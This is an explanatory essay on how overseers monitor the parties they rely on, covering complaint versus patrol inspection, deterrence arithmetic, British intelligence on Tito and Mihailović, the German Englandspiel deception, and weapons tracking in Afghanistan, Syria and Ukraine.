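An overseer can look for violations herself or wait for others to report them. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Critics had accused the US Congress of neglecting its duty to oversee government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly preferred fire alarms, giving citizens and interest groups the means to complain and stepping in when they did.

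Complaints can save inspectors a great deal of effort. Suppose ten of 1,000 factories are breaking the rules. An inspector who visits 50 at random will find, on average, 0.5 violators. If neighbours complain about six of the violators and, mistakenly, about 14 other factories, she can follow up every complaint in 20 visits and find six violators.

Those neighbours are also an independent channel, and they can report a chimney that the factory left off its list.

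But complaints come only from people who notice the harm, can tell who caused it and feel safe saying so. Neighbours will complain about a smell, but may not complain about a gas that raises their risk of cancer twenty years later. People outside an AI company are unlikely to complain about a model that only its staff use. Relying on complaints also favours people with time, money and organisation, and a rival may complain just to cause trouble. If the inspector made no patrols, the four violators in the example whose neighbours stayed silent could go undetected for ever. It makes sense for her to respond to complaints where victims can see the harm, and to make her random visits where they can't.

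### Where penalties stop working

Deterrence also requires the overseer to carry out the punishment. Let c be the chance that she takes away the gain and imposes the penalty after catching a violation. The condition becomes that pqc must be at least g/(g + F). With g at 1, F at 4 and c at 0.5, she has to catch 40 per cent of violators instead of 20. If c is below 0.2, deterrence fails even if she inspects everyone and catches every violation, just as inspecting everyone fails when q is below 0.2.

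A low c is common where the overseer depends on the party she oversees. A government may be unwilling to stop arming the only force fighting its enemy, and a regulator may hesitate to close the only factory that makes an essential medicine. The monitored party can often see this too. More inspectors would then make little difference. The overseer would do better to find a second supplier, or to threaten a smaller penalty that she would actually impose, such as delaying one shipment.

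Another difficulty is that a very large harm can exceed the violator's wealth. Kaplow and Shavell assume in their main analysis that the maximum penalty, which they suggest treating as the violator's wealth, is at least as great as the harm, though they say their main results do not depend on this. If a company worth £10 million causes £1 billion of damage, it bears only 1 per cent of the cost even if it is certain to be caught.

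That need not ruin deterrence, because the threshold g/(g + F) depends on what the violator gains and loses, not on the harm to everyone else. A company that would gain £1 million if undetected and lose £10 million if caught still has good reason to obey when the chance of detection is above 9 per cent. But the overseer has to estimate g, F and q, and some violators are reckless or mistaken about their own interests. She can correct her estimates after the first few violations if the harm is modest, but if it is enormous and irreversible, she may not get a second attempt, and a later penalty cannot undo the harm.

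For such harms, the timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy. Avenhaus models a facility that gains more the longer a violation goes undetected, but is certain to be caught at the year-end inspection. Suppose it gains 6 from a full year's violation and loses 4 when caught. With only the year-end inspection, a violation that starts in January yields a net gain of 2. If there is an equally thorough inspection halfway through the year, no violation can last more than six months, so a violator gains at most 3 and still loses 4, for a net loss of at least 1. Interim inspections cannot help if the harm is done in a single afternoon. The overseer then needs to check before the dangerous activity begins and have the power to refuse permission.

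## British archives on the Yugoslav resistance, 1941 to 1944

Axis forces overran Yugoslavia in April 1941, and King Peter and his government fled, eventually to London. Two resistance movements formed: the Chetniks, mostly Serb royalists under Draža Mihailović, and the Partisans, led by the communist Josip Broz, known as Tito. By autumn they were fighting each other as well as the occupiers. Britain backed Mihailović, whom the exiled government made its minister of war in January 1942. Two years later Britain was arming Tito and preparing to withdraw its officers from Mihailović's camps.

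Tito and Mihailović both wanted British weapons, so each had reason to present himself as the one who was really fighting the Germans. Most of the reports that reached London came through channels that one of them could influence. Historians can now compare those reports with the enemy signals that British codebreakers were reading at the time.

### Reports from Mihailović's camp

Britain relayed Mihailović's radio messages, which were self-reports, to his government in exile. *The Special Operations Executive and Yugoslavia, 1941-1945* (Williams, 1994) describes the route. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, picked up a message and gave it to SOE, which passed it to the Foreign Office. The Foreign Office passed it to the British ambassador, who gave it to the exiled government if everyone along the way agreed. By October 1943 SOE's Cairo office was holding about a hundred undelivered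 messages, one of them ten months old. The Yugoslavs had by then set up their own secret link. The Germans were also listening. According to *The secret messages of Marshall Tito* (2013), they learned from the traffic between Mihailović and his government that he distrusted his British liaison officers and suspected them of colluding with Tito.

In November 1941 Mihailović reported that he had stopped the civil war, news of which had alarmed London. Without checking his claim, London congratulated him and promised supplies, including weapons, on condition that the resistance stayed united under his leadership. Hudson, the one British officer who might have contradicted him, had lost radio contact, and Mihailović refused to see him for months. They had quarrelled because Hudson had been in contact with Tito and had decided to stop British supplies. But Williams thinks Mihailović also had an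 obvious reason to keep Hudson from telling London that the communists would never accept Mihailović's leadership.

SOE did not realise until March 1942 that the civil war had resumed. MI6 had been more sceptical from the start. Cripps recounts that in late 1941 MI6 told military intelligence that Mihailović's men seemed to be fighting the communists rather than the Germans. It had probably formed this view from decrypted signals.

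Liaison officers who lived as Mihailović's guests still sent home news that damaged him. Hudson reported that some Chetniks were close to the Italians. In a speech at a christening in February 1943, Mihailović put the Partisans first among his enemies and said he would deal with the Germans and Italians last. Bailey reported the speech, which caused a furore in London.

Bailey's reports were less reliable on events outside Mihailović's camp. Earlier that month he had reported that the Partisans were in a desperate position and that their defeat might suit Britain best, although he had little or no recent information about them. When Mihailović left without explanation in March, Bailey guessed correctly that he had gone to fight the Partisans. Bailey also thought Mihailović might be meeting the Germans and Italians, but had no way of finding out.

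### Reports from Tito's camp

Tito's visitors depended on their host just as heavily. Major Terence Atherton of SOE reached Tito's headquarters in March 1942. The Partisans showed him documents they described as proof of Mihailović's collaboration and took him to see the front, but they did not let him use their radio. Tito told Moscow that the mission was convinced. Atherton never got a report out to SOE. He slipped away in April to look for Mihailović and died on the journey. Investigators concluded that a local Chetnik had killed him for his gold.

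Captain Bill Deakin, who parachuted in to join Tito in May 1943, had a working radio, but the Partisans still chose much of his evidence. Vlatko Velebit, the officer Tito assigned to him, took him to a stream each afternoon with a bundle of captured documents, and later called this his "system of indoctrinating Deakin". Velebit selected the documents, though they may well have been genuine. Deakin did not know that Velebit had negotiated with the Germans in March 1943. Deakin also turned down a chance to question three captured Chetniks, on the grounds that Britain could not be party to a civil war.

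Brigadier Fitzroy Maclean, a Conservative MP whom Churchill had picked to lead a larger mission, arrived in September 1943 and spent only a few weeks in the country, much of that time walking between Tito's headquarters and the coast. His report that November put Tito's strength at 220,000. The minister responsible for SOE had used a figure of 65,000 that summer, and Maclean's own later accounts never gave so high a figure again. Maclean had not been to Serbia, but he credited Tito with 30,000 men there. Williams blames the errors on Maclean's sources, all of whom were Partisans.

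By then Brigadier Charles Armstrong was with Mihailović and Brigadier Maclean was with Tito. MacVeagh (1944), the American ambassador to the exiled government, thought Armstrong seemed as favourable to Mihailović as Maclean was hostile. An overseer can learn more from two reporters with opposed leanings than from either alone, but the British did little to compare the two. Bailey suggested visiting Tito's headquarters, but Cairo refused. In November 1943 Armstrong and Bailey sent a long assessment at almost the same time as Maclean sent his. Theirs reached the Foreign Office sixteen days after its date, when Churchill had already left for a conference, taking Maclean's figures with him. Maclean had his own line of communication, whereas Armstrong had to use SOE's, and Williams argues that the delay can only have happened in SOE's Cairo office.

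The British also had a source who did not stay at one headquarters. Rapotec, a Slovene on a joint mission of SOE and the exiled government, landed in January 1942, met resistance groups in Split and Zagreb, and reached Turkey in July with a great deal of detailed information. SOE wrote two reports from what he said but made no great effort to get the rest. The historian Stevan Pavlowitch, whom Williams cites, suspects that no one wanted to hear an account as complicated as Rapotec's.

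### What the decrypts added

German units in Yugoslavia relied on radio because the country's communications were primitive and the resistance kept disrupting them. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, read many of their signals. It also read messages from the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, and some between Tito and the Comintern, the Moscow body that directed foreign communist parties. Neither resistance leader controlled the German signals. The Germans did not know the British were reading them, so they had no reason to slant them for a British audience.

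The decrypts let London follow the battle for which Mihailović had left his headquarters. Between 20 and 25 March 1943 he was directing an attack on Tito's forces around the town of Kalinovik, and the Italians were transporting Chetnik reinforcements there. The Partisans won, although Bailey had expected the Chetniks to win, and an Abwehr agent reported that the Partisans had nearly captured Mihailović. British officers had already heard about Chetnik dealings with the Italians, and the decrypts now showed that Mihailović was personally commanding men whom the Italian army was helping to move. A military intelligence report in April noted that the Partisans had beaten the Chetniks decisively even after 200 miles of running battle with the Germans.

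In May and June the Germans attacked both movements. General Löhr, who commanded the German army group in the Balkans, reported the results on 22 June, and Churchill had the decrypt the same day:

| | Killed | Taken prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Germans | 583 | not given |
| Partisans | 7,489, and probably another 4,000 | not given |
| Chetniks | 17 | nearly 4,000 |

Cripps calls the contrast between the two movements stark, but part of it came from German orders. Another decrypt had shown that the Germans planned to round up the Chetniks and put them in camps, whereas they had set out that winter to annihilate the Partisans. Men who expect prison have less reason to fight to the death than men who expect to be killed. Even so, 17 deaths among some 4,000 men suggests that very few of them resisted.

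That autumn the codebreakers obtained the full text of a treaty between the German command and Lukačević, one of Mihailović's principal commanders. Lukačević agreed to stop fighting the Germans in his part of southern Serbia and to act with them against the Partisans. Churchill received a copy. The treaty was better evidence than the papers Velebit had shown Deakin, because no rival of Mihailović had selected it. But it did not prove that Mihailović had approved the agreement, and an earlier decrypt had shown him refusing to let another commander, Đurišić, help the Germans against the Partisans.

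### Who could read them

Britain protected the secret by keeping the decrypts from most officials, including the two organisations that were supposed to develop policy on the Yugoslav resistance. The table is based on Cripps.

| Reader | Access to decrypts on Yugoslavia | Position in the 1943 debate |
|---|---|---|
| SOE London | None | Keep backing Mihailović |
| Foreign Office | Until autumn 1943, only diplomatic decrypts and heavily disguised summaries | Keep backing Mihailović |
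| SOE Cairo | Some Abwehr messages, decrypted locally | Support Tito |
| MI6 | The decrypts on Yugoslavia | Support Tito |
| Military intelligence | Almost all the relevant decrypts | Backed Mihailović at first, then moved towards Tito |
| Chiefs of Staff | Reports drawn from decrypts | Support Tito |
| Churchill | A daily box of raw decrypts | Moved towards Tito |

In June 1943 Churchill asked the intelligence services for a report on Yugoslavia, but the Foreign Office and SOE London wrote it. They recommended wholehearted support for Mihailović, and contact with the Partisans only to reconcile the two sides. The Chiefs of Staff objected that secret sources showed the Chetniks in Herzegovina and Montenegro to be "hopelessly compromised" by their relations with the Axis, and that the Partisans deserved the strongest support. The Foreign Office could not examine this evidence, but grudgingly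 agreed to send the Partisans supplies if the Chiefs were satisfied by the information they had.

Cripps thinks the wrong people wrote the report, probably through incompetence. Williams describes something more deliberate at about the same time. SOE Cairo had sent Churchill a paper saying that Mihailović was now effective only in eastern and central Serbia. The paper missed Churchill, and officials in London decided not to show it to him. They had SOE London write one they considered more suitable. The minister responsible for SOE sent Churchill the London version on 18 June, with news that the Axis had broken up Tito's army. The decrypts soon showed that much of that army had escaped.

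Access to the evidence may not fully explain why the people who saw it chose Tito and the people who did not chose Mihailović, because the two groups also wanted different things. The Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep German divisions busy, while the Foreign Office was thinking about who would govern Yugoslavia after the war. Reading the decrypts also changed minds slowly. Military intelligence still firmly supported Mihailović in February 1943, and Major David Talbot Rice, who analysed the Yugoslav material there, did not advise giving the Partisans all possible support until the end of September. Britain had been trying to supply both sides since late June.

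### The two bridges

In December 1943 the British told Mihailović to blow up two important bridges in Serbia or lose their support. This was an attractive way to check on a monitored party because an observer can see whether a bridge is still standing, so nobody would have to take Mihailović's or Tito's word for the result.

Cripps argues that the demand served mainly to justify a decision Churchill had already made. Churchill had told Stalin and Roosevelt at the Tehran conference at the end of November that he was abandoning Mihailović. He could not reveal the decrypts, so he needed a reason he could give Parliament, the press and the exiled governments.

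The diplomatic record mostly supports Cripps. According to a British account that MacVeagh passed to Washington, Churchill told King Peter on 10 December that Britain had "irrefutable" evidence of Mihailović's collaboration and might soon suggest dropping him from the cabinet. Two days later the British ambassador drafted a plan that depended on whether Mihailović carried out an unnamed operation, almost certainly the bridges. In MacVeagh's summary, Britain would withdraw its missions and end supplies if Mihailović failed. If he succeeded, Britain would consider continuing military support but would still try to remove him from the cabinet.

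So the test was not quite a sham, since passing it might have kept some supplies coming. Mihailović missed the deadline of 29 December, and the British gave him a few more weeks. By then, MacVeagh noted, their practical help to him was "virtually nil".

Mihailović's failure is also weak evidence about what his men could do. Williams recounts that after Italy surrendered in September 1943, they blew up four railway bridges in one day around Mokra Gora, and then another at Višegrad. The BBC credited the Partisans. By December Mihailović had little reason to expect a reward for destroying more. He also had to consider reprisals, because in 1941 the Germans had begun executing a hundred civilians for every German soldier killed. Refusing to blow up a bridge could therefore mean that he was working with the enemy, was protecting Serb villagers, or no longer believed British promises. To tell these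 apart, the British would have had to offer him a worthwhile reward for success, which they had mostly stopped doing.

Early in 1944 the Foreign Office approved the withdrawal of the liaison officers. The British ambassador told MacVeagh that he would go on denying that Britain had decided anything until it became politically useful to say so. The withdrawal also weakened British intelligence, because it removed the British observers best placed to see what Mihailović did next.

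### Where the decrypts fell short

The German signals were independent of Tito and Mihailović, but they were still German officers' reports to their superiors about their own operations. General Löhr had reason to give Berlin a high count of enemy dead. His "probably another 4,000" was an estimate, and Churchill relied on it even though the British had no second count to check it against.

Some signals were deliberately false. On 2 May 1943 the German high command told Löhr that it would engineer an incident to justify moving troops into Italian-held territory against the Chetniks. On 13 May Bletchley Park decrypted a report that Chetniks had attacked German forces. This was the invented incident, which the British could recognise because they had already read the plan. Anyone who had read only the second message would have credited the Chetniks with an attack that never happened.

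The decrypts also did not cover things that the Germans did not discuss by radio, or discussed in signals that Bletchley Park did not read. In March 1943 the Partisans held talks with the Germans, which began with an exchange of prisoners. The Partisans then asked for recognition as a regular army and proposed to stop fighting the Germans so that they could concentrate on the Chetniks. Velebit told the Germans that the Partisans would also oppose a British landing on the coast. A ceasefire held for more than six weeks, until Hitler ended the talks. Two Abwehr decrypts revealed that a German agent was negotiating with the Partisans, but not what they were negotiating about. The British could see from the rest of the traffic only that the Germans had stopped advancing.

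Mihailović's people had found out more. On 22 March Bailey passed on their report that the Partisans were talking to the Germans in Sarajevo, with details of who was taking part, and asked whether SOE could confirm it. George Rendel, then Britain's ambassador to the exiled government, thought the report interesting but suspect because of its source, and he doubted that the Partisans would co-operate closely with the Germans. His caution was reasonable, but the two decrypts supported the report, and someone who had seen them might have taken it more seriously. SOE and the Foreign Office had Bailey's report, while military intelligence and MI6 had most of the decrypts.

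German radio traffic may also have given too favourable a picture of the Partisans. Units reported whatever was attacking them, and the Partisans fought in the open more often than Mihailović's men, who, military intelligence believed, preferred sabotage. Quiet sabotage, or years of organising for a later rising, would have left fewer traces in German situation reports than a battle.

The messages Britain decoded included Mihailović's refusal to help the Germans, a hint of Tito's talks with them, and instructions from Moscow on how Tito should handle the British. These are hard to reconcile with the claim, in a pro-Mihailović article from Ljudi govore, that Britain decoded only the Balkan messages that suited Churchill's plans.

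### What changed British policy

At the time, the public heard only about the liaison officers. TIME's *The Balkans* described their reports reaching the British commander in the Middle East. When Churchill defended his policy to the Commons in February 1944, he cited Deakin and Maclean. Later writers generally assumed that Maclean's report had been decisive.

The dates are evidence against the view that Maclean's report caused Britain's shift to the Partisans. Talbot Rice had recommended full support for the Partisans more than a month before Maclean reported, and the Chiefs of Staff had been arguing for it since June. In 1987 remarks published by the Churchill Centre (2011), Maclean said that intercepted signals he had known nothing about had raised Churchill's doubts before the mission was sent. *Signals intelligence, the British, and the war in Yugoslavia 1941-1944* (Brashaw, 2001) also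 concludes that the decrypts drove the change, but it uses the same body of signals as Cripps.

Williams calls Maclean's report probably the most influential document that any British officer in Yugoslavia produced. He shows that Churchill used its figures throughout November, and in December Churchill was still telling the Yugoslav prime minister that the Partisans had more than 200,000 men. The decrypts gave Churchill good grounds for supporting Tito, and Maclean's inflated numbers made it easier to argue that Mihailović no longer mattered.

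A second explanation is the influence of James Klugmann, a communist and Soviet agent who joined SOE's Cairo office in 1942 and lobbied colleagues on Tito's behalf. According to H-Soz-Kult, hardline anti-Communists in the West have claimed ever since that such infiltration helped Tito deceive Churchill. Churchill did meet two of Klugmann's colleagues, Deakin and Brigadier Keble, in Cairo in January 1943. Keble then gave him a report that guerrillas in Croatia and Slovenia were holding down thirty Axis divisions. Williams counts 31 in all of Yugoslavia, only seven of which took part in the main offensive against the Partisans.

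Cripps replies that Churchill was already following events through his own decrypts. SOE Cairo was also using intercepted German signals, which Deakin and a colleague plotted on a map to show where the Partisans were active. Klugmann's politics may explain his enthusiasm for that map, but they could not have affected what the Germans wrote in their signals.

SOE Cairo's treatment of Mihailović is harder to defend. Besides the delay in the Armstrong and Bailey report, Williams describes a series of contradictory orders that halted sabotage just as local Chetnik commanders had agreed to carry it out. At the time, Cairo was complaining that Mihailović did too little. Confusion could explain much of this, but the overseer's own office was limiting the activity by which it judged him.

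One of the last pieces of evidence against Mihailović also came through a liaison officer. In November 1943, as the Foreign Office was about to argue that Britain could not abandon him, two telegrams arrived from Cairo suggesting that he had ordered his men to collaborate with Milan Nedić, who ran Serbia for the Germans. The telegrams were based on a garbled account from Lieutenant-Colonel Cope, who could not read Serbo-Croatian. Mihailović had actually ordered reliable men to join Nedić's forces, take their clothing and weapons, and desert when he gave the word. Williams suspects that the Chetnik commander who told Cope about the order deliberately misled him.

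Other historians consider what Britain wanted from Yugoslavia as well as the intelligence it received. The Western Allies had told Stalin, who was facing 185 German divisions, that they would not land in France in early 1943. Guerrillas who fought at once were therefore more useful to Churchill than a royalist army that was waiting for the Allies to arrive. Chris Murray, in an article summarised in Defence Report's *New Publication*, stresses such competing aims, political and military, immediate and long-term. His point is compatible with Cripps's. Churchill could learn from the decrypts who was fighting the Germans, but he had already decided that this mattered most. A minister who cared more about keeping communists out of power could have read the same signals and gone on backing Mihailović.

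The archives can establish much of what people knew and when they knew it. They show that Churchill and the Chiefs of Staff had strong evidence of Partisan fighting and Chetnik collaboration before Maclean went to Yugoslavia, and that SOE London gave its advice without that evidence. They show much less about how Churchill weighed the evidence, because the head of MI6 and the director of military intelligence regularly briefed him in person and left no record of what they said, and the digest of decrypts that so impressed him in July 1943 is missing. The files also cannot settle whether he chose well. Williams concludes that SOE's involvement brought no significant military advantage and made the civil war worse, which would be a serious criticism of the policy even if every decrypt had been accurate.

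## Records of other aid to wartime partners, from the Netherlands to Ukraine

SOE usually knew whose camp a report from Yugoslavia had come from, but it misidentified the source of its reports from the Netherlands. From March 1942 until late 1943, it sent agents and weapons to what it took for a growing Dutch resistance, while German military intelligence was writing the replies to its messages.

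### Security checks in the Netherlands

SOE gave each radio operator a security check, a deliberate mistake to make in every message. If the Germans captured an operator and forced him to transmit, he could leave out the mistake to warn London. The check could show whether an operator was transmitting freely, but a free operator could still be misinformed or lie.

The Germans captured SOE operator Huub Lauwers on 6 March 1942, four months after he had parachuted in. According to englandspiel.eu, a German specialist had worked out SOE's code system the month before. But someone who can read a message can't tell which of its mistakes are deliberate. Lauwers's security check was to make an error at every sixteenth letter. In the messages the Germans had seized, the errors happened to fall in the word "stop", so he told them that his check was to misspell "stop". He then transmitted under German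 supervision without the real check and waited for SOE to notice.

SOE told him to receive another agent. The Independent recounts that this agent, code-named Watercress, landed on 27 March and was soon captured too, as were those who followed. London radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks", which revealed to the Germans that the checks existed. By April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London. Malcher writes in *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* that SOE's Dutch section believed it had 62 underground networks with about 420 civilians in training. The same German office ran all the channels that appeared to confirm one another.

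TracesOfWar's *England game* describes how MI6 in London did act on a missing security check, breaking off contact with a captured operator, Willem van der Reyden, who had left his out on purpose. MI6 also handled SOE's radio traffic at first, under a September 1940 agreement that Gregory describes.

SOE's laxity is easier to understand if free operators often forgot their security checks, or if poor reception garbled them. Suppose SOE thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the Germans hold an operator, and that free operators omit the check from 20 per cent of their messages and captured ones from 80 per cent. One missing check then raises the chance of capture to about 17 per cent, which hardly justifies abandoning him. Five in a row raise it to 98 per cent, but only if the omissions are independent of one another. If SOE decides that this operator never learned to use his check, the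 fifth omission adds almost nothing to the first. That interpretation also suited SOE's Dutch section, which would otherwise have had to admit that it had lost its network.

Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, wrote in his memoir that he grew suspicious for a different reason. Agents in other countries made coding mistakes under stress, but the Dutch agents made none. A colleague then ended a message to the Netherlands with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as German operators did, and the man at the other end replied "HH" without thinking. Marks published this more than fifty years later, so it is weak evidence of what SOE knew at the time. Both tests were still sensible, because they used habits that the Germans did not know they had to imitate.

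SOE also had trouble finding an independent channel. The Netherlands bordered no neutral country, so couriers could rarely get out. Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge, wrote that he blew up a barge in Rotterdam to fake sabotage, and had the Dutch press report that an attack ordered by London had failed, when no one had attempted it. When two captured agents escaped and reached Switzerland in November 1943, Giskes used his radios to tell London that they were now working for the Gestapo. The British locked them up when they reached England. The Germans captured about fifty agents in all and killed most of them.

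### Arms through Pakistan in the 1980s

The CIA bought weapons for the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army, but Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI) decided who got them. Mohammad Yousaf, the brigadier who ran ISI's Afghan bureau from 1983 to 1987, described the system in *The Bear Trap* (1992), written with Mark Adkin. The CIA delivered the weapons to Pakistan. ISI stored them and trucked them to seven Afghan parties, which passed them to commanders inside Afghanistan. Pakistan would not let Americans deal directly with the parties. By Yousaf's figures, Gulbuddin Hekmatyar's party received 18 to 20 per cent of the weapons in 1987, and the smallest party received 3 to 5 per cent. Yousaf said that ISI rewarded parties that fought well, but ISI itself judged how well they fought.

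The CIA could count what it landed in Pakistan, but to learn what reached the front, it needed sources that ISI, Pakistan's intelligence service, did not control. In *Ghost Wars* (2004), the journalist Steve Coll describes several, including satellite photographs and Afghan commanders whom the CIA paid without telling ISI. Britain had its own contacts with Ahmed Shah Massoud, a northern commander who got little from ISI.

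A commander on the CIA's payroll could say whether a promised shipment had arrived, and a photograph could show whether a depot he claimed to have destroyed had burned. Neither source could give the CIA a total for the whole programme. Commanders wanted more weapons, so they had reason to complain of being short-changed. If a commander received 60 of 100 rifles, the CIA still did not know whether the other 40 had gone missing in an ISI warehouse, at party headquarters or on the road.

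From 1986 the programme included Stingers, American shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Participants said that a commander had to hand in a fired launch tube before he could get another missile. A used tube was good evidence of a launch, but not of a hit. According to a US Army study, the rebels shot down 269 aircraft in about 340 launches, a success rate of 79 per cent. The political scientist Alan Kuperman pointed out in 1999 that this figure relied on the rebels' own claims.

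The tubes also provided no evidence about missiles that commanders had kept. Coll reports that the CIA had supplied between 2,000 and 2,500 Stingers and thought in 1996 that about 600 were still missing. By then it was buying them back.

### Filmed launches in Syria

The CIA supplied some Syrian rebel groups with TOW anti-tank missiles from about 2014. Journalists who interviewed rebel commanders reported that fighters had to film each launch, and in some accounts return the spent casing, before they could receive more missiles. Because the programme was secret, the evidence for these conditions comes from press reports, which relied largely on what the rebels said. The rebels posted many launch videos online, which is consistent with those reports.

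A rule like this can work well because it limits how much a partner can steal. Suppose a donor gives a group five missiles and replaces each one only on proof that the group has fired it. A group that sells a missile can't supply the proof, so it never gets a replacement. The group can therefore sell at most five missiles, however long the programme lasts, whereas it could have sold 100 if the donor had sent that many at the start.

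A group can get around the rule by firing at something worthless, filming one launch from two angles, or borrowing another group's casing. The donor could stop the last two by checking serial numbers. Wasted missiles would be harder to prevent, because the rule resupplies a commander who fires his last two missiles at an empty truck but not one who saves them for a tank attack. Even a genuine video of a burning tank shows only one good shot. To judge whether a group is effective, the donor would also need to know whether it held its ground and how often it missed when it didn't have to post the film.

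The Defense Department ran a separate programme in Syria, where the independent evidence was less favourable. In September 2015 the US military denied reports that a unit it had trained had handed equipment to an al-Qaeda affiliate. It then announced that the unit had admitted surrendering six trucks and some ammunition, about a quarter of what it had been issued, in return for safe passage.

Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found on battlefields, reported in 2017 that an anti-tank missile exported from Bulgaria to the US Army was found with Islamic State in Iraq 59 days later. A recovered weapon proves that supplies leaked, which a launch video could not reveal, but it does not show who was responsible or how much else was lost.

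The donor's own records were also poor. HSToday's *U.S. Military Did Not Account for Nearly $715 Million in Weapons* reported that an inspector general found the US units supplying Syrian partners against Islamic State had no central list of the equipment. The units had also left nearly 4,100 weapons, including machine guns and grenade launchers, in metal shipping containers outdoors.

### Soldiers on the Afghan payroll

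The United States paid most of the cost of the Afghan army and police until August 2021, and Afghan commanders supplied the names of the men to be paid. Commanders could list men who had deserted, died or never existed, and keep their wages. In 2016 a provincial official told the Associated Press that about 40 per cent of the forces enrolled in Helmand did not exist, but this was his own estimate and had not been audited.

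Congress had created a special inspector general, SIGAR, to watch spending on Afghanistan. In two audits in 2015, SIGAR found that Afghan units recorded their own attendance with little American supervision. About a fifth of the police received their pay in cash from an agent their ministry had appointed, and the agent might take as much as half of it.

The main remedy was biometric enrolment, in which officials recorded each man's fingerprints, irises and face and linked the record to his entry in a new payroll system. This made it much harder to invent a soldier or enrol the same man twice. In 2017 the US command stopped paying for more than 30,000 people whom it could not confirm. SIGAR reported that the official size of the forces fell by about 42,000 when the command began counting from the new system in 2019. The command attributed the fall mainly to the new method of counting.

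Enrolment shows that a person existed on the day he gave his fingerprints. He may since have deserted or died, and a commander who doesn't report this can keep collecting the man's pay. A commander can also enrol a cousin who stays at home and splits the money with him. To catch either, an inspector would have to make a surprise visit and scan the men present, but most units were in places that American advisers had stopped visiting.

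SIGAR put the Afghan forces at about 300,000 in its last report before the Taliban took Kabul. Khalid Payenda, finance minister until the month Kabul fell, later told the BBC that most of them did not exist. No one has verified his claim, and he had an interest in blaming the generals. Many of the men who surrendered in 2021 were real soldiers, and even an accurate payroll would not have predicted the collapse. When SIGAR studied the causes, it stressed the loss of American air support, the departure of the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft, and the effect of the US withdrawal on morale.

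### Inventories of sensitive weapons in Ukraine

American law requires the Defense Department to keep track of certain weapons after it gives them away. For the most sensitive, such as Stingers, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night-vision devices, the rules require an inventory by serial number. An item is overdue if nobody has inventoried it within 90 days of its entry in the department's database, or within a year of its last inventory.

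The US embassy in Kyiv closed in February 2022, and American staff did not resume limited inventories inside Ukraine until that October. In December the Defense Department changed its rules so that a partner in a war zone could conduct the inventories itself. *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), by the department's Office of Inspector General, reports the results.

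| | June 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sensitive items provided | $1.69 billion | $2.61 billion |
| Share overdue | 60% | 12% |
| Value of overdue items | $1 billion | $200 million |

An overdue item is one that nobody has counted recently, and it may still be in the right warehouse. Newspapers had nonetheless treated the earlier figure as a scandal. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps ‘delinquent’ tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024) correctly reported that the United States had failed to track the weapons properly. The improvement is just as easy to misread. Staff removed an item from the overdue list if Ukraine reported that it was on hand or that it had been fired, lost or destroyed. Part of the fall in overdue items therefore came from Ukrainian statements about weapons that no inspector can ever examine.

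Those statements were often late. In the Ukrainian report for early 2024, 49 per cent of the entries for items fired, lost or destroyed concerned events before November 2023. Two-thirds of the items overdue for inventory that April had arrived in 2022, and nobody had ever inventoried 91 per cent of those. Over half of these uncounted items were expendable, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles. DoD OIG concluded that Ukraine had probably fired many of them before anyone recorded their serial numbers. That is plausible given how intense the fighting was, but it is an inference rather than a count.

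The reports also contained mistakes. Ukraine listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, and later reported them as on hand. Such errors deserve attention because someone selling a missile would falsely report it lost. But Ukraine's own later inventory exposed these errors, which a thief would have had good reason to prevent.

Ukraine's inventories were better than the American database in one respect, because they included serial numbers that the database lacked, among them those of night-vision devices that the United States itself had sent. The largest gap concerned weapons that other countries had bought from the United States and passed on. In a sample of 175 such items, 52 had no inventory data, and only one of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample had a recorded initial inventory. Of 141 items the United States had sent directly, staff had entered 137 in the database within 45 days.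 American offices in the donor countries often did not hear about the transfers. In one case the database listed a batch of Stingers as being in Ukraine, while the American office in the donor country believed they had never been shipped.

DoD OIG recommended making one body responsible for notifying the American offices at both ends of each transfer. The Defense Department agreed with the intent and said it would help the State Department, which approves the transfers, write such a policy. The inspector general left the recommendation open until it saw proof.

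Later reports are favourable. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who reports on American aid to Ukraine, recorded that a compliance visit in January 2025 had given the American office in Kyiv and Ukraine's defence ministry the highest rating, "satisfactory". The office called Ukrainian cooperation "exemplary". *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), the inspector general's report for April to June 2026, repeated that the department had found no credible evidence that anyone had illicitly diverted or misused the weapons.

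How much weight that deserves depends on how likely the department would be to find such evidence. Ukraine reports its own losses and says that all of them happened in combat. It also reports suspected captures by Russia, which the department does not count as diversion. If a corrupt officer sold a missile and reported it as captured, the records would show a combat loss. Nothing published suggests that this has happened on any scale. But the State Department bureau that equips Ukraine's police and border guards cannot send its own staff close to the front. It has had no outside monitor since March 2023 and was still looking for a new one in the summer of 2026.

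A poor inventory is also weak evidence against a partner. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reported that in November 2024 the department had records for only 44 per cent of the sensitive items it was supposed to monitor in Israel, compared with 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. Investigators blamed a shortage of staff and changed conditions in Israel. Even a complete inventory doesn't measure how well an army fights, because it counts a Javelin missile in a warehouse as a success and records one that destroyed a tank only as one item fewer to track.

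### Why donors accept weak checks

A donor may reasonably tolerate some theft. Suppose each missile that reaches the right hands brings the donor 3 units of benefit, and each diverted one does it 5 units of harm. Sending missiles is worthwhile as long as fewer than three in eight are diverted. If the donor is confident that the true share is well below that, a better count would not change its decision, and it has little reason to quarrel with its partner over one. But if a diverted missile might bring down an airliner, and so does 100 units of harm, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. This may be why the CIA asked for Stinger tubes back but not spent rifle cartridges, and why the Defense Department counts Javelins by serial number but not artillery shells.

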